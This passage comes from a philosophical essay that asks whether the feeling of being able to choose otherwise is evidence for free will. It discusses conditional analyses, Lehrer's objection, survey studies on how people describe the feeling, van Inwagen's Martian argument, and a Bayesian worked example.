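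"I could have gone" may also express a moral judgement. His tiredness may explain why he stayed in. When he brushes it aside, he refuses to treat it as a justification, but he need not be denying that it was a cause. Similarly, a teacher who tells a pupil "You could have checked your working" is holding the pupil to a standard, and has probably formed no view about whether the pupil's brain is deterministic. The reviewer's honest man does say outright that nothing else need have been different. He may be sincere, but being honest about his guilt gives him no special knowledge of what caused him to act.

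One could reply that if the man ought to have gone, and nobody ought to do what they cannot do, then he could have gone. But then he infers his ability from a moral belief rather than discovering it by introspection. A compatibilist can also accept the inference and say that "could" means only that he would have gone if he had chosen to. The reviewer would need to show that people are guilty only of acts they could have avoided with the whole past unchanged, and remorse alone does not show that.

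Schopenhauer trusted the feeling of responsibility but not the feeling that our choices have no causes. He reconciled the two by saying that people are really responsible for their characters. Janaway asks why, if the experience of acting misleads us about causes, we should trust it about responsibility. Anyone who treats remorse as evidence on one of these points but not the other faces the same question.

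### The two readings written out

Let S be a person who did one thing and could, as we say, have done another thing, B. On the conditional reading, this means:

*If S had wanted to do B, S would have done B.*

On the unconditional reading, it means:

*Some possible course of events with the same past and the same laws of nature has S doing B.*

The student's first impulse was to accept the invitation, so in one sense she did want to go, but she didn't go. "Wanted" in the conditional must therefore mean wanted on balance, taking into account the exam and everything else.

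The conditional allows the past to be slightly different, while the unconditional reading holds it fixed. Let H be a complete description of the world up to the instant before S answers, and let L be the laws of nature. The unconditional reading requires that H, L and "S does B" can all be true together.

If determinism is true, they cannot, because H and L then entail what S actually does, and "S does B" contradicts that.

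Suppose that the student lives in a deterministic world and follows the rule from earlier, going out when she is rested and staying in when she is tired. At seven o'clock she is tired. H includes her tiredness, and H and L together entail that she declines. The unconditional reading is therefore false, because there is no possible course of events with the same past and laws in which she goes. But if she had slept that afternoon and wanted the party more than an evening with her books, she would have gone, so the conditional reading is true.

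The unconditional reading can also be true when the conditional one is false. Suppose that her decision is undetermined, that she still has to get the address from her friend by phone, and that her phone cuts off half of all calls at random. In one possible course of events, she decides to go, the line holds and she gets there, so the unconditional reading is true. But it is not true that she *would* have gone if she had wanted to, because the line might have failed. So neither reading follows from the other.

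The unconditional reading requires at least that such a course of events exist. A libertarian may want more, since a mere accident in the agent's brain could bring it about.

### Lehrer's objection to the conditional analysis

Many compatibilists have held that "could have done otherwise" means "would have done otherwise if one had wanted to", a view called the *conditional analysis*. Sekatskaya and Schurz report that naturalistic analytic philosophers widely accepted it until J. L. Austin and Lehrer criticized it in the 1960s. If the analysis is right, people in a deterministic world could often have done otherwise, because they would often have done otherwise if they had wanted to.

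The standard objection comes from Lehrer (1968), in *Cans without Ifs*. Using "chosen" where he writes "willed", his argument concerns three statements:

1. S would have done B if S had chosen to.
2. S could have done B only if S had chosen to.
3. S did not choose to do B.

Statements 2 and 3 together entail that S could not have done B. If all three statements can be true together, then statement 1 can be true of someone who could not have done B, so statement 1 cannot be what "could have done B" means.

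Lehrer was answering Bruce Aune, a defender of the analysis, who had objected in 1967 to an earlier version of this argument. Aune said that Lehrer had no right to assume the statements were consistent, because the same method could "refute" the definition of a brother as a male sibling. The statements "he is a male sibling", "he is an only child" and "if he is an only child, he is not a brother" have a consistent logical form, but they cannot all be true, because an only child has no siblings. Someone who accepts the conditional analysis will likewise say that statement 1 contradicts the other two taken together. Lehrer therefore needed a case in which all three of his statements were plainly true.

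He imagined being offered a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and cannot bring himself to choose one. If he had chosen one, he would have taken it, since his hand works and the bowl is within reach. But as things are, he is unable to touch them. The case of Luke, who cannot choose to leave the house, has the same structure.

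Lehrer also imagined a demon implanting a device in his brain that paralyses him when he does not choose to act. The candy is the better example because his aversion is there before he makes any choice. The paralysis begins only when he has failed to choose, so one could argue that he was able to act until then.

A defender of the analysis might also require that the person was *able* to choose B. But if the analysis applies to choosing as well, being able to choose B means that he would have chosen B if he had chosen to choose it. We could then ask whether he was able to choose to choose it, which starts the regress that Schopenhauer wanted to avoid.

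Aune's own view was that choosing is not a voluntary action, so a person's inability to choose otherwise need not limit their freedom. If a man decides to hold his breath, his decision makes it impossible, in a sense, for him to breathe at that moment. But he is still free, because he ruled out breathing by using his freedom. This is right about the man holding his breath, but it does not help with the red candy, because the aversion prevents the person from making the choice at all.

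Compatibilists do better with the earlier test of whether the person's way of deciding responds to reasons. Suppose the host offers Lehrer's man a hundred pounds to eat a red sugar ball, or tells him that she made them herself and will be hurt if he refuses. He sees that these are good reasons to eat one, but he still cannot choose to. The student, by contrast, would have gone if her friend had said that she was moving abroad in the morning. The student has the capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, and she used it when she declined.

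This lets a compatibilist distinguish an ordinary reluctance from a phobia without saying that either is undetermined. Gary Watson (1982), in his introduction to *Free Will*, similarly says that we can tell ordinary thieves from kleptomaniacs without supposing that the thieves' choices lack causes. Such a capacity resembles a disposition, such as fragility or solubility, the examples used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities. A dry sugar lump is soluble even if the past has determined that nobody will ever put it in tea.

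The reply deals with the candy case, but it doesn't draw a sharp boundary, because the man might manage to take a red ball if his child's life depended on it. A libertarian will say the reply still doesn't show that the student could have accepted given only the reasons she had. The compatibilist can agree but deny that free will requires this ability.

### What introspection would have to reveal

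Introspection could show that the student had an unconditional ability to go only if it made her aware that nothing in the past had settled her answer. She is aware of a few things that came before it, such as her first impulse and her worry. She would have to know that neither these nor anything outside her awareness, including whatever was happening in her brain, settled it. Not noticing a cause is different from noticing that there is none.

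On the conditional reading, the feeling has to show much less, but still something she cannot find by looking inward. At seven o'clock she did not want, on balance, to go, so to know what she would have done if she had wanted to, she has to suppose a desire she did not have and work out what would have followed. By Mill's own rule, that we are conscious of what is and not of what can be, nobody is conscious of a conditional ability either. Mill partly avoids this objection by adding "(or am convinced)" when he says he feels that he could have chosen the other course, since one can be convinced of something by inference. Grünbaum does not avoid it, because he says that the feeling "discloses" the ability.

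A counterfactual may not be something that one could observe. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, argues that conditional statements express judgements about one thing on the supposition of another, rather than ordinary factual judgements. People often make these judgements with some uncertainty. On this view, when the student says that she would have gone if she had wanted to, she supposes that she wanted to and asks how likely it is that she would have got there. She might say 95 per cent, based on what she knows about the buses and how she usually behaves once she has made up her mind.

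People can be badly wrong about what they could do if they wanted to. A smoker says for years that he could stop if he wanted to. One January he wants to stop more than he wants anything else, but by the middle of the month he is smoking again. Before he wanted to stop, he felt sure that wanting to would be enough. He learns from the relapse that it wasn't, but he could not learn from any later event whether he might have stopped the previous January with every desire the same. The student makes a similar test whenever she wants to go out and then goes, and this gives her a better reason for confidence than anything she felt at seven o'clock.

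## What people report about the feeling of freedom

Mill and Grünbaum introspected and reported feeling only that they could have acted otherwise if they had wanted to. Other philosophers, introspecting just as carefully, have reported feeling that they could have acted otherwise without that condition. Either some of them have misdescribed the feeling of freedom, or they do not all have the same feeling.

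### Philosophers who look inward and disagree

John Searle asks his readers to attend closely to their experience of ordinary actions. He says they will sense that they could do something else at that very moment, with "all other conditions remaining the same." Timothy O'Connor, a libertarian, writes that his reasons do not seem to cause him to act. It seems to him that he produces the decision in view of his reasons, and that he "could have, in an unconditional sense, decided differently." If the student felt what O'Connor describes, the unread chapters would have seemed to her like something she took into account rather than something that made her decline. Campbell's remark that the choice lay with him "quite absolutely" describes a similar feeling, though he added that everyone must make the experiment for himself.

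Two philosophers whose theories gained nothing from this sort of description also accepted it, which is a reason to doubt that libertarians report such an experience only because their theory needs it. Lehrer wrote in 1960 that the description fitted what he found by introspecting, and that he could not believe others found anything different. Deery (2014), in *Is agentive experience compatible with determinism?*, counts him as a compatibilist. Hume, who was certainly a compatibilist, also thought that people have an experience of this kind, though he called it false.

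Others find much less when they introspect. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley held that a man choosing between fruits can be conscious only that nothing stops him from taking the one he likes better. Daniel Dennett says that we wait to see how we are going to decide, and that the decision "bubbles up to consciousness from we know not where." Nahmias and colleagues collected these descriptions and many of the opposing ones.

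Philosophers disagree even about particular cases. Terry Horgan thinks that a mother who leaps into a river to save her drowning child still experiences herself as able to do otherwise. Capes, in *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience*, reports that he has no clear sense of another option when he grabs his toddler to keep him from running into traffic. At other times, he feels that what he does is at least partly up to him.

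Some of these disagreements may be about different experiences. *On Libertarianism as an Explanatory Hypothesis* (Kissel, 2019) lists ten experiences that philosophers have described as appearing free, including seeming to be the source of one's choice, seeming to have several courses of action available, and seeming to cause an action without anything causing one to do so. A person could have one of these without the others. At seven o'clock the student may have felt that both answers were available without feeling that nothing was causing her to give the one she gave. Descartes told his critic Pierre Gassendi that Gassendi denied free will only because he had failed to have the right experience. Kissel thinks it much less likely that Gassendi had never had any of the ten.

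### The 2004 survey

Nahmias and colleagues objected to philosophers treating their own introspection as everybody's. They did not expect ordinary people to describe their experience without any theory at all, but thought that they would at least have less of one to defend. They asked 96 undergraduates to imagine having made a tough decision between two alternatives and then thinking, "I could have chosen otherwise." The students were taking introductory philosophy but had not yet studied free will. They chose the statement that best described what they would have in mind:

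- **A.** I could have chosen otherwise even with everything at the moment of choice exactly the same.
- **B.** I could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as the considerations that came to mind or the desires I felt.
- **C.** Neither of these.

Sixty-two per cent of the students chose B, which agrees with Mill, 35 per cent chose A, which agrees with Searle, and 3 per cent chose C. Neither man, therefore, was describing what everyone would say.

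Answer B differs slightly from the conditional reading. On the conditional reading, a person *would* have chosen otherwise given a different desire. On B, they could have done so *only* if something had been different, and a student might tick it to mean "As things stood, no."

B could also appeal to some libertarians. Suppose the student thinks that, with everything before it the same, she could have turned her mind to her friends at the party instead of the exam, and would then have said yes. She would probably tick B, because a different consideration would have come to mind. But she believes she had an unconditional ability to direct her thoughts differently a few seconds before she answered. Nahmias and colleagues expected libertarians to reply this way, and wondered whether people feel that they control which considerations occur to them.

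The same team asked 33 people to imagine missing a short putt and thinking, "I could have made that putt." J. L. Austin had insisted that by this he meant he could have made it in precisely the same conditions. Only 24 per cent agreed with him. Forty-three per cent said that something would have had to be different, and another 24 per cent said that they sometimes make such putts and sometimes miss them, which is a claim about a general ability.

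All these people were describing a decision or a putt they remembered or imagined. To get closer to the experience, the team asked twelve people to choose one of three apartments while saying their thoughts aloud. They said things like "Five miles from campus — that's too far." Nobody mentioned a self that settled an otherwise open choice. This is weak evidence that they felt nothing of the kind, because people rarely mention what they take for granted, such as the pavement feeling solid as they walk.

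Training people to notice more creates a different problem, because they may learn to have an experience rather than discover one they already had. In 1927 the psychologist Honoria Wells published a study of six trained observers, including herself, who chose between pairs of drinks over hundreds of trials and described each choice immediately. Many reports described the choice as passive, such as one that a drink "seemed to draw me." The observers also reported that something in the choice was escaping them. After they were told to watch for it, they began to report an experience of "self-activity", using terms from the theories they had studied. Wells compared them to beginners learning to see what is under a microscope. But a biologist who doubts what a beginner sees can look down the same microscope, and nobody could check the observers' reports that way.

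### Sleds, charities and buttons

Deery and colleagues made four criticisms of the 2004 survey:

1. It told people to think "I could have chosen otherwise", so the decision they had in mind may never have come with that feeling.
2. It asked about a past decision, when the feeling was no longer there to examine.
3. It asked about tough decisions, which invite another sense of "could". Martin Luther, according to legend, refused to renounce his writings with the words "I can do no other." He might have ticked B to express his commitment, while still feeling that it was up to him whether to renounce them.
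4. People may not have understood what it meant for everything to be exactly the same.

Their own three online studies used the same procedure. People first faced a choice and rated whether it felt as if they could take either option. Only those who agreed went on to a lesson about determinism, which was called "causal completeness". In the lesson's example, Barack Obama would pick Joe Biden as his running mate again if everything up to that choice, including his thoughts, happened the same way again.

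Two questions then tested whether people had understood. One asked whether, according to causal completeness, Mount St Helens would have erupted even without the earthquake that supposedly caused it. Anyone who said yes had confused determinism with fatalism, the idea that some things will happen whatever comes before them. The other checked whether people realised that earlier events would mean Obama *had* to decide as he did. People who answered wrongly got an explanation and a second try, and those who failed again did not continue. The rest rated, from 1 to 7, whether determinism would conflict with what they had reported.

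In the first study, some of the 84 recruits imagined sledding towards a fork in a snowy path and deciding which way to steer. They then rated the statement that, if causal completeness is true, there is "something mistaken about how that decision felt ..." Others imagined that the ride had happened many years ago, and judged whether it would be a mistake to say they could have gone the other way.

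The second study had 155 recruits and used real choices as well as imagined ones. People decided which of two charities would get 50 cents, and in two of the three groups the researchers actually donated the money. They reworded the final question because "mistaken" might have suggested that people were wrong about what they had felt. The new wording was that, if causal completeness is true, "I couldn't really have chosen differently than I did."

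In the third study, 106 participants faced two buttons, one of which paid a five-cent bonus. One group reported on feeling able to choose either button. The other reported on feeling unsure which button paid the bonus, then rated whether, if causal completeness is true, they had actually known which one it was.

| What people reported on | Number who answered the last question | Mean rating (midpoint 4) |
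|---|---|---|
| Sled, imagined as happening now | 27 | 4.93 |
| Sled, imagined as long ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| Two tree charities, imagined choice | 35 | 5.60 |
| Two tree charities, real choice | 37 | 5.78 |
| Tree charity or childhood cancer charity, real choice | 40 | 5.85 |
| Two buttons, feeling able to choose either | 41 | 5.34 |
| Two buttons, feeling unsure which paid | 38 | 2.66 |

A mean above 4 indicates that people tended to see a conflict with determinism. All seven means differed from 4 by more than chance would readily explain. In the second study, whether the choice was real or had moral weight made no detectable difference.

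The last row is relevant to a suggestion the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made in 1961. Someone who says that a plate which survived a fall "could have broken" may mean only that, for all anyone knew, it was going to break. If people meant only this by "I can choose either", they would see no conflict with determinism, since a person can be unsure what they will do even if it is already determined. The people who reported on their uncertainty saw that it was compatible with determinism. Those who reported on their ability to choose mostly said that determinism conflicted with it, so they probably had something other than ignorance in mind.

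The first study also weakens one of the team's criticisms of the earlier survey. The team had predicted that people looking back on a choice would see less conflict than people imagining it as present, but found no significant difference. The majority for B in 2004 may therefore not have resulted from asking about the past.

### How much the later studies show

The main weakness is the wording of the last question, which in the third study did not mention the feeling, although the instructions just before it did. People had recently learned that, under causal completeness, Obama had to choose Biden. When they agreed that they themselves couldn't have chosen differently, they may have been applying that lesson. Two reviewers also worried that people might use "can" loosely when they describe the feeling and strictly after the lesson. Deery and colleagues replied that the sled study used different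 wording and got the same result. That is a fair answer, but the sled study used the ambiguous word "mistaken", and its present-tense version had the smallest group and the lowest mean of the six that concerned ability.

It would have helped to ask people whether, if determinism is true, they would still have gone left if they had wanted to. Someone who said yes, and also agreed that she couldn't really have chosen differently, would have shown that she could use both readings of "can". The researchers would then have needed to ask which reading matched what she had felt. The question about uncertainty doesn't show which reading people used. Learning that everything has a cause tells nobody which button pays five cents, so people could reject that statement however they understood "can".

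The first question is also odd, because "I can go left or go right" follows logically from "I can go left", which is true even if it is determined that the person will go left. Deery and colleagues doubt that people read it this way, because they would then have had no reason to see a conflict with determinism.

In 2011, Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray argued that people see a conflict between determinism and free will because they misunderstand determinism. The 2013 results give this little support, because people who first misunderstood determinism and had to be corrected saw less conflict than those who understood it at once. They averaged 4.82 against 5.96 in the imagined choice between tree charities, and 4.25 against 5.60 in the button choice, though the second gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. If people's answers depend on how well they understand a philosophical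 thesis, they can't simply be reporting a feeling.

The two surveys do not strictly contradict each other, since one person could side with the majority in both. In the first, she might say she could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different. After learning about causal completeness, she might agree that, with everything as it was, she couldn't really have chosen differently. The sled question is harder to reconcile with these answers, because she would have no obvious reason to call her feeling mistaken.

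Deery and Nahmias, who led the two surveys, wrote about the question together in *The Experience of Free Agency* (2023). They call the evidence that bears on it "extremely limited" and say that it appears to support both sides. They agree that compatibilists still have to explain why some people describe at least some of their choices in the libertarian way.

### What it would be like to experience an action as undetermined

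Some philosophers doubt that people can experience their choices as undetermined at all. Richard Holton wrote in 2009, in a passage that Capes quotes, "I have no idea how that could be the content of an experience." Tim Bayne took a similar view in 2016, holding that experience could no more represent determinism as false than it could represent the date on which the Taj Mahal was completed. A visitor can see that the building is white and has a dome, but has to learn the date some other way.

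A libertarian can reply that the experience can conflict with determinism without being about determinism. A traveller who sees the sun overhead has an experience that is accurate only if it is not midnight there, even if he isn't thinking about midnight. Similarly, the student may have felt that two paths led onward from the moment she held the phone. Deery suggests that the experience represents the future as open in roughly this way. If determinism is true, only one path actually led onward from that moment.

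This answers Holton and Bayne only if the student felt she had options of a kind that determinism rules out, and she may not have. A road map shows both roads at a fork, and it is accurate even if the driver is certain to turn left. If her feeling presented her options in the same way, it could be accurate in a deterministic world. To find out whether it did, she would have to know whether she felt only that each option was available, or also that nothing had yet settled which one she would take.

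Horgan thinks that introspection cannot tell her. In his view, attending to an experience reveals the experience, but judging what would have to be true for it to be accurate is a further step, and on this question people do it unreliably. He admits that he is tempted himself to judge that the feeling conflicts with determinism. He thinks the temptation comes from confusing two claims:

- My experience does not present my action as determined by my earlier states.
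- My experience presents my action as *not* determined by my earlier states.

The student did not experience anything as settling her answer. The libertarian description requires that she also experienced that nothing settled it. The difference is like that between not seeing a spoon because the drawer is closed and looking into an open drawer and seeing that there is no spoon. Horgan thinks that she cannot tell by introspection that her experience was of the second kind.

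People can easily tell the difference with drawers, so Horgan needs to explain why they can't with choices. *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?* (Horgan and Timmons 2022) offers an explanation. People sometimes experience one thing causing another, as when they watch one billiard ball strike a second or see a boulder rolling towards them. They experience their own actions as quite unlike this. That doesn't show that their actions aren't causal processes, though it is easy to think it does. The processes that control heartbeat and digestion are causal, and nobody experiences those as like a rolling boulder either.

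Horgan and Timmons point out that nobody seems able to call up two versions of the feeling, one that includes nothing about causes and one that presents causes as absent, and notice how they differ. By contrast, a person looking at a ripe tomato can tell by attending to her experience that the red seems to be on the tomato's surface. They conclude that deciding which version of the feeling one has is "too subtle and too demanding" a task for introspection alone.

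The philosopher Shaun Nichols, who co-wrote the 2013 studies, raised a difficulty for Horgan's explanation. People don't experience the causes of a headache either, but they don't conclude that their headaches are undetermined. If they make this mistake about choices, something about choices must encourage it. One possible answer is that people assume they would be aware of whatever settled their decisions, but don't assume this about headaches. Capes mentions such an assumption as one way to explain the libertarian description. If this is right, the student infers that her choice was open because she finds no cause and believes she would have noticed one.

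Horgan's second explanation uses the philosopher David Lewis's observation that what a person "can" do depends on which facts are under discussion. Lewis could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, in the sense that he had the right larynx and nervous system, but he couldn't once the discussion included the fact that he had never learned the language. Horgan thinks that merely asking whether freedom is compatible with determinism brings every fact about the past under discussion, so no determined action counts as free. If so, the lesson on causal completeness in the 2013 studies would have changed what people meant by "can" before they rated the last statement.

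Deery replies that people can doubt whether someone was free even when no one has mentioned determinism. In an example of Harry Frankfurt's, a neurosurgeon stands ready to control Jones's brain if Jones is about to make the wrong choice, but Jones makes the right one unprompted. People may well wonder whether Jones could have done otherwise, and they seem to be using "could" in its everyday sense. This shows that strict standards are not the only source of such doubts, but the lesson may still have changed the standards people applied.

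Horgan and Timmons, who are compatibilists, also argue that the feeling probably contains no information about causes. One of their reasons is that the feeling helps people distinguish their own actions from things like the boulder, but experiencing those actions as undetermined would not obviously help any further. They do not claim to have found this through introspection, and they concede that libertarians can resist much of the argument. The limit they set on introspection is also a problem for Grünbaum, who claimed to learn from the feeling itself that it was not a feeling of an undetermined choice. If introspection cannot show that it is such a feeling, it cannot show that it isn't.

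### What a survey can settle

People in these surveys had, remembered or imagined a feeling, and then judged what it meant or what would make it mistaken. The percentages and means describe those judgements, which Horgan doubts that anyone can make well. Deery and colleagues reasonably reply that a person's judgement about her own experience is some evidence of what it is like, unless there is a particular reason to think she has misread it. Horgan has offered such a reason, but nobody has shown that it explains the answers people gave.

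Better methods could make the reports match the feeling more closely. *Introspection and the phenomenology of free will* (Horgan and Timmons, 2011) discusses several, including one developed by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt. His participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments, and they note what they were experiencing just before it went off, so they have much less to remember. Suppose a woman's beeper sounds as she reaches for one of two sandwiches, and she writes that she felt she could take either. She is unlikely to add "with the whole past and the laws of nature the same." If a researcher asks whether that was part of the feeling, she has to work out an answer, as the people with the sleds and buttons did.

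Even a perfect report of the feeling of freedom would leave open whether the feeling is accurate. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A survey could establish that nearly everyone sees them as unequal, but someone would have to measure the lines to find out whether they are. Deery and colleagues, whose results favour the libertarian description of the feeling, say they are not inclined to treat it as evidence that choices are undetermined. If all 96 students in 2004 had ticked A, philosophers would have known much more about what people think they feel, but would still have needed another way to find out whether any of those students could have chosen otherwise.

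## Whether the feeling is evidence if a determined agent would have it too

A person who could not have chosen otherwise might feel just as free as one who could. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have used this possibility to argue that the feeling of freedom is worth little or nothing as evidence. They need only show that people would have the feeling either way, and can leave open whether it represents a choice as undetermined.

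### Causes that nobody notices

Spinoza wrote in his *Ethics* (1677, quoted in Capes) that people believe they are free "simply because they are conscious of their actions, and unconscious of the causes" that determine them. One of his examples is a drunk man who knows what he is saying but not how much of it is due to the wine. He thinks he is freely speaking his mind, and once sober he wishes he had kept quiet.

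Capes doubts that people believe in free will simply because they are ignorant of what causes their actions. He suspects that if they lost the feeling of freedom but stayed just as ignorant, many would stop believing in free will or believe in it less firmly. He is probably right, but the objection requires only that a person can have the feeling while something she does not notice settles her choice.

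In *Consciousness and Free Will*, Caruso traces the belief partly to the assumption that people would notice whatever settled their decisions. He rejects this assumption because much mental activity is unconscious, including some that guides judgement and the pursuit of goals. He concludes that the argument from introspection "loses all its force."

That conclusion is a little hasty, since even a careless search gives some evidence. If a man spots his keys only half the time when they are in the drawer, looking there and not seeing them is still some evidence that they are elsewhere. But the student is in a worse position because, as Schopenhauer argued, she can notice a motive without noticing whether it made her decision necessary. If people never notice that a cause settles their choice, then failing to notice this gives them no reason to think that no cause did.

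Hempel (1958), in *Determinism and Freedom*, imagined a timid man in a hypnotist's audience who gets up to make a speech. The man may sincerely say that he felt completely free in choosing to speak, even though he was following the hypnotist's earlier instructions. Hempel thought the feeling irrelevant to whether the choice had a determining cause. To settle that, we have to find out whether a general law connects the choice with some earlier event, and a friend who heard the instructions and knows something about hypnosis is better placed to judge than the speaker.

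Hempel applied the same standard to determinists. The philosopher Brand Blanshard had supported determinism by citing the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who looked inward for the constraints on his choices. Hempel answered that people can be badly wrong about their motives, and that introspection cannot establish a general law linking motives to actions.

Somebody could at least tell Hempel's speaker what had happened to him, but nobody could tell the people in a story van Inwagen published in 1983. Martians implant a tiny device in every human brain at birth. Whenever a person has to make a decision, the device causes them to decide as required by a table of instructions that the Martians drew up before the person was conceived. The student's table requires her to decline at seven o'clock that evening, and she deliberates and declines without suspecting anything. Van Inwagen argues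 that if introspection could show people that they have free will, it could also show them that they have no such devices. It obviously cannot do that, so it cannot show them that they have free will.

Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, made the same point in 2004 without using Martians as an example. People are aware of their desires and decisions, but not of the neural or subconscious causes behind them. Pereboom says that the experience that leads people to believe in libertarian free will would be the same if such causes determined their decisions and they were unaware of enough of them. He concludes that the evidence from experience is "not especially impressive." This conclusion is milder than van Inwagen's and harder to answer, because it concerns how strong the evidence is, not whether it amounts to proof.

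### Whether possible deception cancels evidence

Lehrer replied to Hempel in 1960 that people can have adequate evidence for something even though that evidence might deceive them. A man who sees a light in his neighbour's window has good reason to think that she is at home, even though she may have gone out and left the lamp on to deter burglars. Lehrer added that if the mere possibility of deception cancelled evidence, we could not base beliefs on sight or hearing either.

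According to Capes, if the timid speaker knows that the hypnotist probably put him under, he has an undercutting defeater and should stop relying on how free he felt. Most people have no reason to suspect anything like this. Alfred Mele argued similarly in 1995, on behalf of compatibilists, that reasonable people do not let hypotheses with little or no evidence stop them from believing what they experience. Capes thinks libertarians can say the same about determinism, because he knows of no compelling evidence that it is true of human action.

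This works better for hypnosis than for determinism. Few people ever meet a hypnotist, so the student can be fairly sure that none hypnotized her before seven o'clock. She has no similar grounds for thinking that determined choices are rare. Lacking evidence that her choice was determined does not entitle her to believe that it wasn't, just as lacking evidence that a hidden coin landed heads would not entitle her to believe that it landed tails.

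Compatibilists are in a better position than libertarians here. They only have to rule out hypnosis, Martian devices and the like, which they have good reason to think are uncommon, whereas libertarians also have to rule out determinism.

### Telling free from unfree activity

Michael Maher, a Jesuit psychologist writing around 1900, denied that his belief in freedom rested on ignorance of causes. When he concentrated, deliberated or resisted a temptation, he thought he knew what was causing his mental activity, because he was doing it himself. He had also felt the opposite, when unwelcome ideas came to him against his will or rival impulses pushed him back and forth. He thought he understood freedom better for having felt both, since a man who was always hungry would have only a poor idea of hunger.

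When the student's friend rang, a picture of the party came into her mind unasked, and a little later she deliberately turned her thoughts to the exam. Only the second felt like something she was doing. Spinoza's remark does not explain the difference, because she was equally unaware of what was happening in her brain both times.

But Maher compares efforts with things that merely happened to him. He needs to distinguish efforts that were determined by something earlier from efforts that were not. Someone who can always tell coffee from tea may still be unable to tell regular coffee from decaf. To test whether she can, someone would have to serve her both and record which was which. Choices can't be tested this way, because nobody knows which of them, if any, are undetermined.

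It also does not help that he causes the effort himself. The student may have turned her own mind to the exam, and something earlier may have made it certain that she would. Maher appealed to William James, who had described how much can depend on whether one idea holds our attention a second longer than another. James believed in free will, but he did not think that introspection could establish it. He wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* that once a person has given an idea a certain amount of attention, it is impossible to tell whether they might have given more or less.

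Maher also asked whether, if he was free, he could have been any more clearly conscious of it. Perhaps not, but whether the feeling is evidence also depends on how likely he would be to have it if he were not free.

### The parallel with scepticism about the senses

Guillon (2013), in *Van Inwagen on introspected freedom*, argues that the Martian argument is inconclusive unless one is prepared to be a sceptic about perception. Suppose scientists could keep a woman's brain alive in a vat and feed it the signals her eyes would have sent. One could then argue that she can't find out by looking that there is a cup on the table, because if she could, she could also find out by looking that she is not a brain in a vat, and she can't.

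Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion, though philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. According to Capes, Guillon thinks any answer to this argument will also answer the Martian argument.

Capes adds his own case, in which Martian devices directly produce people's thoughts and movements, so that nobody who has one ever really acts. His experience of typing a sentence does not support the claim that he has no such device. If this kind of failure were enough to show that the feeling of freedom supports nothing, it would also show that his experience of typing does not support his belief that he typed the sentence. Capes finds that implausible, and most people will too.

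*The Evil Demon in the Lab* finds that several sceptical arguments that start from the possibility of deception about how people access their own minds fail. This may help the student defend her report that she felt tempted, or that going *seemed* open to her. It gives less support to the claim that going *was* open, which depends on more than her present mental states.

The parallel gives us a reason to reject van Inwagen's argument as it stands, but not to trust the feeling as much as we trust our eyes. The woman who sees a cup can reach for it or ask someone else whether it is there. If she is not in a vat, these checks will usually expose an ordinary mistake, such as taking a reflection for a cup. She has made thousands of such checks and knows roughly how often her eyes mislead her. Nobody has ever checked in this way whether a choice that felt undetermined was undetermined.

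### A worked example

Capes thinks the Martian argument, when recast as an argument about evidence, relies on the false principle that evidence for a claim is also evidence for whatever we know the claim entails. When a zoo visitor sees a striped, horse-like animal, its appearance is evidence that it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule painted with stripes. But its appearance is no evidence that it is not a painted mule, since a painted mule would look the same. Capes, who takes the example from Roger White, thinks the feeling of freedom can likewise support the claim that one has free will without supporting the claim that one has no Martian device.

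Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose there are three possibilities for a choice. It may be free in the libertarian's sense. Something the person cannot detect, such as a Martian device or an ordinary brain process, may have determined it. Or the person may be visibly compelled, like an addict who gives in to a craving he is fighting.

| Possibility | Starting probability | Probability of the feeling if this is true | Probability given the feeling |
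|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.40 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Secretly determined | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Visibly compelled | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

We get the last column by multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the feeling, which gives 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and then dividing each product by their sum, 0.55.

The feeling raises the probability that the choice was free from 0.40 to about 0.73, so it is evidence of freedom, as Capes says. It also raises the probability that something secretly determined the choice from 0.10 to about 0.18. The probability that nothing secretly determined the choice therefore falls from 0.90 to about 0.82, even though a free choice entails that nothing did, so Capes is right that the principle is false.

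Pereboom could accept all these figures. Freedom was four times as likely as secret determination both before and after the feeling. Both became more likely only because visible compulsion became less likely. Even if the feeling had ruled out visible compulsion completely, the probability of freedom would have risen no higher than 0.80.

This limit is serious because people who doubt free will rarely do so because they think everyone is visibly compelled. At seven o'clock nobody was holding the student's door shut, and she was not fighting a craving to study. If she already knew this, she would start with probabilities of 0.80 for freedom and 0.20 for secret determination, and the feeling would change neither.

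The result also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Suppose a sceptic gives freedom 0.10 and secret determination 0.40, leaving everything else the same. The feeling still raises the probability of freedom, to about 0.18, but it raises the probability of secret determination to about 0.73. Two people could therefore have the same feeling, reason about it equally well, and reach opposite conclusions.

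A compatibilist would divide the possibilities differently. Suppose 0.09 of the original 0.10 probability of secret determination belongs to ordinary brain processes that respond to reasons, and 0.01 to manipulation. The compatibilist counts the 0.09 as free, so the probability of freedom starts at 0.49 and rises to about 0.89.

Libertarians might dispute the assumption that a secretly determined person would certainly have the feeling. If the chance were only one half, freedom would end up eight times as likely as secret determination instead of four times. But libertarians would need a reason to expect determined people to have the feeling less often. A determined person who deliberates also has to think of more than one option as available, since otherwise there would be nothing to deliberate about, and that may well feel much the same.

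In a 2006 paper, White himself drew a conclusion from cases like the zebra that is less convenient for Capes. The stripes cannot make it less likely that the animal is a painted mule, so a visitor who is confident that it is a zebra must already have had reason to think that painted mules are rare. She has such a reason, because zoos have little to gain from painting mules. The student would similarly need a reason to think that secret determination is rare, and the feeling cannot give her one.

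Capes claims only that the feeling gives *some* support to the belief in free will. He allows that this may not be enough for anyone to know that they are free, and that the evidence as a whole could favour the sceptic. The numbers support this modest claim, but not the stronger claim, which van Inwagen rejects, that people can find out by introspection that they are free.

### Why no experience could show that free will requires indeterminism

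Suppose the student somehow experienced her choice as undetermined, and the experience was accurate. Capes argues that this still would not show that libertarianism is true. Her experience might show that this choice was undetermined, but not that it had to be for her to be free.

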